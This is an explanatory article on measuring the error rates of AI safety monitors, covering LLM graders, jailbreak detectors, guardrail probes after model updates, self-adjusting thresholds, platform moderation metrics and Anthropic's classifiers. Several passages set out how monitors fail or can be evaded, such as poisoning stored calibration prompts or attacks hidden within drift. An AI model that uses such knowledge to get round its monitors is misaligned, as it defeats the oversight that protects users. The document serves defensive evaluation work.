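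Suppose people label 200 answers chosen at random from a batch and find 14 harmful, or 7%, while the grader flags 32 of them, or 16%. The grader overstates harm by 9 points on this subset. It flags 14% of the whole batch, so the corrected estimate is 14 − 9, or 5%. The human labels alone would give 7%, but the subset has a higher share of flagged answers than the batch, which suggests that it also has too high a share of harmful ones.

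With a weak grader, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ, chosen to reduce the variance. With the fresh-sample error rates above, the best λ is about 0.31, and the estimate is 7 + 0.31 × (14 − 16), or 6.4%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the basic estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is, provided the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent draws from the same population. A poor grader widens the confidence interval, but in large samples a 95% interval still contains the true share about 95% of the time.

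The grader may save little human work when harm is rare. With 200 random labels and a true harmful share of 5.7%, human labels alone have a 95% margin of about ±3.2 points. The margin is ±6.1 points for the sensitivity-specificity correction, ±4.4 for basic prediction-powered inference (PPI) and ±2.9 for PPI++. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction with seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With none of them was it more precise than the same number of human labels alone.

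### When the same labels tune the grader

Prediction-powered inference fails if the company has tuned the grader on the labelled subset. Suppose the grader has the table's flattering error rates on that subset and the fresh error rates on the rest of the batch. It then appears to overstate harm by about 4 points instead of 8, so the estimate is 9.9% instead of 5.7%. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) warns that this kind of overfitting can make scores differ substantially between labelled and unlabelled data.

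The cross-fitted form avoids this without setting any labels aside, much like split-and-swap tuning. With 200 labelled answers, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the labelled answers at random into five groups of 40.
2. For each group, tune a grader on the other 160 answers and use it to score the 40.
3. Score the unlabelled answers with all five graders and average the results.
4. Subtract the average error on the labelled answers from the average score on the unlabelled ones.

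*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how to compute a confidence interval from these scores. In experiments reported in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), this approach gave narrower and more stable intervals than using half the labels for training and half for correction. All the tuning has to be redone from scratch for each group, which a program such as GEPA can do.

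The methods make different assumptions about the labelled answers.

| Method | How people may choose the answers to label | May the team tune on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | Any mix of harmful and harmless answers, if the grader's error rates on each kind match those in the batch | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random from the same population as the batch | No |
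| Cross-fitted form | At random from the same population as the batch | Yes, if each answer's score comes from a grader tuned without it |

Suppose the company labels 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, because a random sample would contain too few harmful ones. The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 5.7% on average, but basic prediction-powered inference gives 19%.

Both methods give negative estimates if people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, as a company might if its reviewers work mainly from flags, and the results aren't weighted for the uneven sampling. The company can instead find the harmful share in each group and weight it by the group's share of the batch. If 33% of flagged answers and 1.3% of unflagged ones are harmful, the estimate is 0.14 × 33% + 0.86 × 1.3%, or 5.7%. If people use earlier labels to choose which answers to label next, the estimate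 needs further adjustments. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though recent extensions allow labels chosen along the way.

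## Thresholds tested on real user traffic and over time

A company can keep its tuning data separate from its test data and still report a misleading error rate if neither resembles the messages its users send. On real chat logs, this mistake has distorted error rates far more than setting the threshold on the test messages themselves would. This is the strongest argument for tuning on real user messages, though a sample separate from the test messages is enough. The threshold also needs updating as users and models change. Monitors that recalibrate themselves do this automatically, but they can also adjust to a rise in harm as if it were normal.

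### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks. MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of 1,600 known harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect checks for internal signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts. They also tested a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. They ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published attacks.

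They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real user messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5%.

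A threshold set on 200 prompts is noisy, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the team set its threshold on equally small sets of ToxicChat prompts, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

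Dolly prompts score lower than real user prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of their 1,600 reference prompts also come from Dolly. The team kept those prompts out of the threshold set, but a detector can learn what a whole collection looks like, as the image detectors described earlier did. This overlap can't be the full explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference prompts and its false-positive rate still rose to between 12% and 17%.

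### Detection at the promised error rate

The team then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured false positives on 500 others. MTK's false-positive rate was now between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector on Llama-2 | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
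|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

The linear probe caught 95.4% of the attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it also flagged a fifth of harmless user messages. It catches only 70.5% when its false positive rate is roughly 5%, so a company that reported "95% detection at 5% false positives" would have overstated detection by about 25 points. Recalibration increased detection in only one of the 20 combinations, HiddenDetect on Mistral, where the Dolly threshold had been too strict and detection rose from 3.7% to 9.4%.

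If the team had set each threshold on the same 500 ToxicChat prompts it used to count false alarms, it would have understated the false-positive rate by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. The Dolly thresholds understated it by as much as 25 points. A company choosing between curated prompts and the batch being judged would therefore do better with the batch, provided it knew which of those messages were harmless. But Tehabsim and colleagues got the same benefit from a separate sample, which avoids this small bias. Thresholds transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat more reliably than from Dolly, though not exactly, so real messages from another service are a partial substitute.

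A very small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks of one kind a detector catches. One family of attacks appends a suffix designed to make the model comply. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a difference of 11 wrongly flagged prompts out of 500 harmless ones. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection on any chat model. MTK averaged 17.4% on Llama-3, despite an AUROC of 0.962.

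Tuning the scores on a known attack can reduce detection of other attacks. Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix attacks raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attacks from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who reported only the targeted family on Llama-3 would have missed the decline in the other families and the declines on Mistral.

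The main MTK figures may themselves be too high. They come from the random seeds in MTK's published code, which determine the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and part of the detector. Compared with seeds 0 to 49, the published seed gave the highest average AUROC for three of the chat models and the second highest for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but a typical run would score lower. Their attackers also used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors.

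### Frozen probes and updated models

Replacing the model behind a chatbot can also make a threshold unreliable, even if users send the same messages. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on a model's internal activity, set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to an updated version of the model. They tested 18 cases across 16 pairs of public models.

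The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the cases. Each factor is the average of the ratios from many random splits of the data.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
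| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A uniform shift in the scores alone can cause a jump this large. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In 57 of 63 tests, the changes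 in mean and spread together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in mean alone did so in 46.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of nine cases, where nearly every update turned a base model into an instruction-following one. Companies that run chatbots more often replace one instruction-following model with another. In the second group, mostly updates of this kind, the rate doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. But the groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that these updates are safer.

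The company can fix the threshold without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts it used originally, scoring them with the updated model and setting the threshold again. In the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. Detection in the first Mistral case was then 35.1%, compared with 79.1% at the old threshold, which gave 15% false positives.

The stored prompts can also show when a repair is necessary. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of those prompts' scores. Across many layers of the models in the first group, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A check based on a fall in AUROC caught only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

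### Changing traffic and false alarms about it

Thresholds can also become inaccurate when people use the same model differently. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects hidden backdoors from how often a large model accepts the words that a smaller model proposes. On ordinary inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems. The detector still ranked backdoored responses well on every kind of input, but a threshold set on one kind was wrong for another. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) set thresholds once, on early weeks of chat traffic, with a target of false alarms in 1% of weeks without an attack. The thresholds fired in 12% of later attack-free weeks.

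An operator can run a second monitor to watch for such drift, but this monitor needs a threshold too. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested one that raises an alarm when a safety classifier has low confidence too often. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm on each stream of traffic. The monitor raised false alarms on 87 of 90 clean streams when its threshold was based on a single estimate of the normal rate of low-confidence items.

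Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the calibration sample and 7.3% of the clean traffic that followed. Over 19,000 items, that difference adds about 230 low-confidence items, whereas chance would typically change the count by about 35. The calibration estimate came from 2,000 items and had a standard error of half a percentage point, but the monitor used it as if it were exact.

Sandoval and Topcu also set the threshold by replay. They simulated thousands of streams from the calibration sample, allowing for uncertainty about its rate, and chose a threshold that rarely fired on them. This reduced false alarms to 8 of the 90 streams. At a looser allowance of 30%, however, both versions fired on all 90, so replay worked only when the threshold was high enough to allow for the difference. The 90 streams were redrawn from one composed stream, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate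 periods of traffic.

A calibration sample can be too uniform as well as too small. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a drift monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference sample. False alarms rose 5.4-fold when the harmless traffic came from a mix of sources, such as code and creative writing, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

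### When the top 1% is no longer enough

Suppose the chatbot company flags the top 1% of each day's 10,000 messages instead of keeping a fixed threshold. On a normal day, 50 messages are harmful and the 100 flags include 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. Then an attack method spreads online, and the number of harmful messages rises to 200. If the new harmful messages score like the old ones, the results are as follows:

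| | Normal day | Surge, top 1% | Surge, old threshold kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Messages flagged | 100 | 100 | about 219 |
| Harmful messages caught | 40 | at most 100 | 160 |
| Detection rate | 80% | at most 50% | 80% |

The old threshold catches 160 of the 200 harmful messages (80%) and flags about 59 of the 9,800 harmless ones. If the 100 messages flagged under the top-1% rule contain the same mix as those 219, the rule catches about 73 of the harmful messages (37%). Precision would rise from 40% to 73%, so the monitor would appear to reviewers to be improving while it missed about 127 harmful messages a day instead of 10.

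The rule has the opposite effect when the harmless traffic changes. If a new feature makes ordinary messages score higher, a fixed threshold could flag thousands of them, while the top-1% rule still flags 100. The company can't tell from a constant 100 flags a day which of these has happened. To find out, it can record how many messages exceed the old threshold and have people read a random sample of the extra ones.

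Shire and Kim measured how a surge in harmful traffic affects a threshold that adjusts to traffic. They recorded what share of unlabelled traffic exceeded the old threshold, then set the new one so that the same share exceeded it after the model update. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and the probes detected 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At a harmful share of 25%, they detected 4% to 7%. A surge doesn't affect thresholds set on stored harmless prompts, and with those thresholds the probes detected 35% to 72%.

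The stored prompts have to stay harmless, though. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts allows ten to score above it. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose above every harmless prompt, leaving only those ten above it. Detection fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. An attacker would need a way to add prompts to the stored set, which may be possible if a company refreshes the set from live messages without checking them.

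### Why the alarm rate stays on target

Some monitors adjust the threshold after every message instead of once a day. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind:

new q = q + η(e − α).

Here q is the threshold, α is the target alarm rate, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the monitor flagged the message and 0 if not. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, each flagged message raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each unflagged message lowers it by 0.0001.

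Adding up these changes over T messages gives

number of alarms − αT = (final threshold − initial threshold)/η.

If the threshold stays bounded, so does the right-hand side, however many messages arrive, and the alarm rate therefore approaches α. Atarmla calls this an accounting identity because it follows from the update rule alone. It holds whether the messages are harmless or harmful, so an alarm rate that stays on target is no evidence that the monitor is catching harmful messages.

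The identity also shows how few extra alarms a surge can cause. Suppose the threshold has to rise from 0.90 to 0.95 before the monitor flags only 1% of messages again. With a step size of 0.01, the surge produces about five extra alarms, (0.95 − 0.90)/0.01, even if it lasts for months. A step size of 0.001 would give about 50, but the monitor would take longer to recover from harmless changes.

Gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden ones. If every score rises by 0.00001 per message, the alarm rate is 1.1% instead of 1%. After 5,000 messages, the scores have risen by 0.05, but the monitor has raised only five extra alarms, spread across all those messages. In simulations with a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

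Operators can recover some of this lost evidence. The constant corrections keep the alarm rate much steadier than it would be if alarms were independent. In Atarmla's simulations, the rate's standard deviation over 800 messages was 0.4 points, compared with 1.06 points for independent alarms. When drift added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, a second detector that used the smaller figure caught it in all 40 runs, while one that used the larger figure caught it in none. Neither raised a false alarm in 40 clean runs. Operators can also track the threshold itself, since its total movement contains the same information as the extra alarms.

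Analysis of the scores alone can't reliably detect every attack. Suppose harmless changes can move the scores up or down by as much as v per message, and the operator wants few false alarms under all such changes. If an attack raises the scores by 2v per message while harmless scores are falling by v, the net rise is v, which is indistinguishable from a harmless change. No method that sees only the scores can flag this attack more often than it raises false alarms. This is a worst case, and labels or other information about the messages could still distinguish the attack from a harmless change. The accounting results are exact only for this update rule and approximate for thresholds based on a moving window of recent messages.

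Recalibrating after an attack can have a similar effect. Sandoval and Topcu ran sequences of simulated attack campaigns, each involving a different kind of harm, against their main monitor, which tracks estimates of the safety classifier's errors. After each successful repair of the system, they added the latest campaign to the reference traffic and recalibrated the monitor. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm. Attack material made up 54% of the reference traffic when one of these campaigns, which involved fraud, began, and 43% when the other did. In a separate experiment with clean reference traffic, the monitor had detected both kinds of campaign in every run. The repairs may have made the later campaigns less harmful, but because there was no alarm, nobody collected the labels needed to check.

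### Weighted conformal adaptation

A more selective way to adapt is to keep the old labelled messages and give more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. Leong tested this with a form of conformal prediction that gives each message a set of plausible labels. It works as follows:

1. For each labelled calibration message, take 1 minus the probability that the safety classifier gave to the correct label.
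2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these values don't exceed.
3. For a new message, keep each label whose value is at or below the cutoff. If exactly one label remains, the system uses it. Otherwise it abstains.

Coverage is the share of messages whose prediction set includes the true label, and it should be about 90% while old and new messages are exchangeable. After a change in traffic, the system trains a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. It weights each calibration message by its estimated odds of being new, limited to between 0.1 and 10. It then recomputes the cutoff with these weights.

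For three of the four safety classifiers, the adaptation had almost no effect because every calibration message received the same weight. The second classifier worked with 768 to 4,096 numbers per message but had only 300 calibration messages, so it could separate old messages from new ones perfectly. It rated every calibration message as certainly old, which pushed every weight down to the lower limit of 0.1.

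The output did not reveal this problem. The procedure still produced a cutoff, and the usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, was absent. Effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a message's weight, and it is low when a few messages carry most of the weight. Here it was 300, the maximum, because all the weights were equal.

When Leong switched from harmless messages to paraphrased harmful ones, coverage for Llama Guard 3 fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the adaptation raised it only to 19%. At least part of that gain came from the weighting formula, which gives the new message a weight of 1 and the 300 calibration messages a total weight of 30. Covering 90% of the combined 31 requires 27.9, which is 93% of the calibration messages, so the cutoff rises slightly. The fourth safety classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, kept useful weights in the same test, and its coverage rose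 from 39.5% to 78.5%. Its coverage rose only 2 points against suffix attacks designed to fool it.

Part of the problem is memorization. For one of the three classifiers, Leong randomly split messages from the same source and labelled one part old and the other new, so there was no real difference between them to learn. The second classifier still got 94% of its training messages right, but its AUROC on held-out messages was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

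Compressing each message's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights prevented the collapse. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did.

These gains are hard to interpret. All the calibration messages were harmless and all the later ones were harmful, so the experiment changed the labels along with the wording. This kind of weighting isn't designed to correct for a change in labels. A set containing both labels also counts as covered, and Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, so some of the regained coverage may come from messages the system would have to pass to a human reviewer. A company using the method can at least detect a collapse by checking how many weights are at the lower limit.

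## How online platforms and AI companies measure their monitors

Companies that run monitors on live traffic have labels for only a small part of it, often just the part that the monitor flagged. The error rates they publish depend heavily on which items people reviewed. Some platforms also find what the monitor missed by labeling random samples of what their users saw. Anthropic has published alarm rates on live traffic for several monitors, using thresholds it mostly set on other data. Rules in the EU and the UK call for evidence of accuracy but let companies choose much of the data behind it.

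### What reviews of flagged posts leave out

Suppose a platform's monitor flags and removes 500 of 100,000 posts, and reviewers find that 400 of the 500 broke the rules, so its precision is 80%. The detection rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,500 posts.

The platform then draws 1,000 of those posts at random, and reviewers find two violations. At that rate, the monitor missed about 199 violations, so it caught 400 of 599, or 67%. Because this estimate rests on only two violations, it is imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of those posts that are violations runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 717 missed violations, which puts the detection rate between 36% and 94%. If the platform labelled 10,000 posts and found 20 violations, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 57% and 77%.

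A platform that labels only flagged posts is also limited in how it can tune its threshold. It can calculate precision at any higher threshold, because it has labels for every post that scores above it, but it can't tell how many more violations a lower threshold would catch. It might set the threshold so that reviewers receive 500 posts a day, or at the lowest score for which 80% of recent flags were right. Neither rule controls the detection rate. Using the second rule and reporting the 80% for the same posts is also test-label selection, so the platform should measure precision again on later flags.

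Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports precision of this kind. Its *Precision* (updated in December 2025) defines the measure as the share of content Meta acted on that really broke its rules, estimated from samples of that content. Facebook has also published a "proactive rate", which is how much of the violating content it acted on was found before users reported it. The rate for hate speech was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) warned that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

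If users in the example report 12 of the violations the monitor missed, the proactive rate is 400/412, or 97%, even though about 187 violations remain undiscovered. The proactive rate is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate, and it rises when users report fewer of the missed violations.

### Sampling what people saw

Facebook prefers a measure that it calls prevalence, which is the share of content views that go to violating posts. Facebook (2019) describes estimating it by sampling the content that people saw and labelling how much of it should not have been there. If post j had Cⱼ views, and Yⱼ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, prevalence is ΣCⱼYⱼ/ΣCⱼ. A missed post with 50,000 views therefore adds more to prevalence than a thousand missed posts with ten views each.

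Prevalence reflects the monitor's misses because the sample includes posts that the monitor passed. But it isn't a detection rate, because it also falls if people post fewer violations or the platform shows violations to fewer users, even when the monitor catches the same share as before.

Random samples are inefficient when violations are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this. Its system has run daily for more than a year:

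1. Give each post a weight of C(s + ε), where C is its number of views that day, s is a risk score from the platform's safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every viewed post eligible.
2. Draw posts at random with probabilities p proportional to these weights.
3. Have a language model label each sampled post under a written policy.
4. Estimate prevalence as Σ(CY/p)/Σ(C/p), summed over the sample.

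Dividing by p corrects for the uneven sampling. If two posts have equal views but one is ten times as likely to be sampled, that post counts one tenth as much when it is. Using scores from the same posts the system measures doesn't inflate the result, because the scores affect only which posts get labels. In a simulation with much less informative scores, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but its 95% interval became 63% wider.

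In production, sampling by score and views found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In the simulation, it narrowed the interval by about 46%. But relying too heavily on the scores widened it. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores, because low-scoring violations were rarely sampled but had a very large weight when they were.

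### Errors in the labels

Even a properly drawn sample can give a wrong estimate of prevalence if its labels are wrong. Suppose 0.1% of posts break the rules, and the language model labeling them detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, nearly double the true figure, and more than half of the flagged posts are harmless.

Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly to avoid false positives, and they have people check a random part of each day's sample. They normally use the uncorrected prevalence, but apply the correction for grader errors described earlier when the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that limit is 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below the limit, the platform would need to check about 30,000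 randomly chosen harmless posts and find no false positives. It can pool checks over many days only if the model's error rate stays the same.

Pinterest also tests its labellers on "gold sets", which are posts labelled by policy experts. The language model's F1 on these was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. But Pinterest adds the experts' corrections of false detections to the gold sets and also uses them to tune the prompts. If the same posts serve both purposes, gold-set scores will be too high. The daily human checks are safer evidence, as long as the company measures accuracy on each new sample before using it for tuning.

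### What appeals can prove

Platforms also learn about wrong removals when users appeal. The share of removals that platforms reverse is a poor estimate of the error rate, because many users don't appeal and those who do aren't typical. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show that reversals still give a lower limit on errors.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If all the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, regardless of which users appealed. The target allows 30,000 wrong removals, so the platform has missed it unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, about 36%, were themselves mistakes. Further appeals can only add to the number of reversals, so the platform can draw this conclusion before the appeal period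 ends.

This argument holds only if each reversal concerns one of the million removals and the appeal applies the same standard to the same evidence. A reversal doesn't count if the user supplied new information or the platform restored the post out of goodwill. A count of all the reversals made in a given month can't be used either, because some would concern earlier removals.

A low number of reversals doesn't show that a monitor makes few wrong removals. If the platform in the running example reverses 30 of its 100 wrong removals, the reversals show only that its error rate is at least 6%, when the real rate is 20%. Likewise, the 12 confirmed user reports show only that the monitor missed at least 12 violations.

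Agarwal and colleagues show that checking whether reversals exceed an audit's upper limit on wrong removals doesn't measure the quality of moderation. In such an audit, experts label a random sample of removals and use it to calculate the limit. Reversals can't outnumber the wrong removals, and a valid 95% upper limit falls below the true number of wrong removals at most 5% of the time. Reversals therefore exceed the limit at most 5% of the time, even if most removals are wrong. When they do exceed it, the error is probably in the audit or the records.

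Reversals and audits can also miss the same errors. If the monitor, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the audit shows high precision and few appeals succeed.

### Alarm rates at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies can't easily measure detection on a random sample of chatbot conversations, because it would contain very few real attempts to get help with weapons. Anthropic measures false alarms on live traffic, by reporting the share that its monitors flag, and measures detection by hiring people to attack the system.

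*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's original monitors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations with Claude. That is about 19 extra refusals, so with sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives refusal rates for four later versions on production traffic. An "exchange" classifier reads the chatbot's answer together with the user's request, and a cascade sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute.

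| Monitor | How Anthropic set the threshold | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone to flag 0.1% of WildChat, first stage to flag most internal test attacks | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | Not stated in the main text | 0.050% |

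WildChat is a public collection of conversations with another company's chatbot, so the data used to tune the first two monitors did not overlap with the data used to report their results. If Anthropic kept those thresholds in production, they were stricter than intended for its own users, by a factor of 2.6 for the exchange classifier. A stricter threshold annoys fewer users but may miss attacks that Anthropic could have caught within its 0.1% budget. As described earlier, thresholds set on curated instructions were looser than intended on real user messages. Setting thresholds on a sample of the company's own traffic would avoid both errors.

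The final system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting on 1 December 2025. The monitor ran in the background without blocking anything. The main text doesn't describe the data used to set the monitor's threshold, so it is unclear whether Anthropic tuned it on similar traffic or even on traffic from the same month. The 0.05% also isn't a false-positive rate, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.

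Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the original monitors' 0.38%, but the first row of the table is a fairer comparison because it covers a newer implementation of the same basic design. The final system refused about a third less traffic than that implementation and slightly more than the other two.

To measure detection, Anthropic counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-stage cascade. The final system's rate is the lowest of the four, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than the cascade. If the two were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

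The researchers did use test labels for selection in one step of the paper, when they combined two classifiers and chose the weight on each that minimized successful attacks on the test set. This probably inflated the results only slightly, because they tuned a single number on about 7,000 exchanges and found equal weights almost as good for the main pair. They also tested only on exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training, which prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognizing one person's style. The vulnerability counts come from people attacking the complete system, so they don't depend on that test set.

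Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements in Kramár and colleagues' paper. They chose thresholds on prompts from a different distribution than their test prompts, so the tuning and test data did not overlap. That makes their error rates more credible for new inputs, but an operator would still need to measure the alarm rate on Gemini's own traffic.

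### What an outside reviewer can verify

A reader of a company's report can check its arithmetic and its description of the test, but usually not the underlying conversations. Outside reviewers sometimes get more access. The independent evaluator METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. METR also used the model's published documentation, other non-public evidence from Anthropic, and its own measurements of the model's capabilities.

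Access to the withheld material can change an assessment of the monitoring, because that material may describe failures missing from the public version. Readers with only the public version can't check whether any are missing.

A monitor's error rates also cover only the activity that reaches it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report. If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions it sees but one action in ten never reaches it, it catches 72% overall, assuming harmful actions are equally common among those it never sees. An evaluation on logged inputs can't reveal that loss, so a company should report the share of activity its monitor sees as well as the detection rate.

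### Accuracy reports under EU law

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their content moderation. Their reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission.

 

A common template for transparency reports under the Digital Services Act has applied since 1 July 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025).

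The law doesn't define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. In the running example, a platform could choose among very different figures:

| Possible measure of accuracy | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of all posts judged correctly | 99.7% |
| Share of known violations that the monitor found before users did | 97% |
| Share of removals not reversed on appeal | 94% |
| Share of removals that were right (precision) | 80% |
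| Estimated share of violations caught (detection rate) | 67% |

The first figure is nearly worthless, because a monitor that flagged nothing would score 99.4%. Using the third would make the check based on appeals circular, because that figure is calculated from the same reversals. Companies must also explain their methods, but the law doesn't require them to declare a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues' check needs such a target to compare with the reversals.

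The first reports in the common template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the platforms had sent to a public EU database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their database records.

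Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies that found X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their database records didn't describe the decisions as fully automated. If a platform's records are inconsistent about which decisions were automated, nobody can tell which decisions its error rate for automated moderation covers, even if the rate is calculated correctly.

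### The UK's accuracy standards

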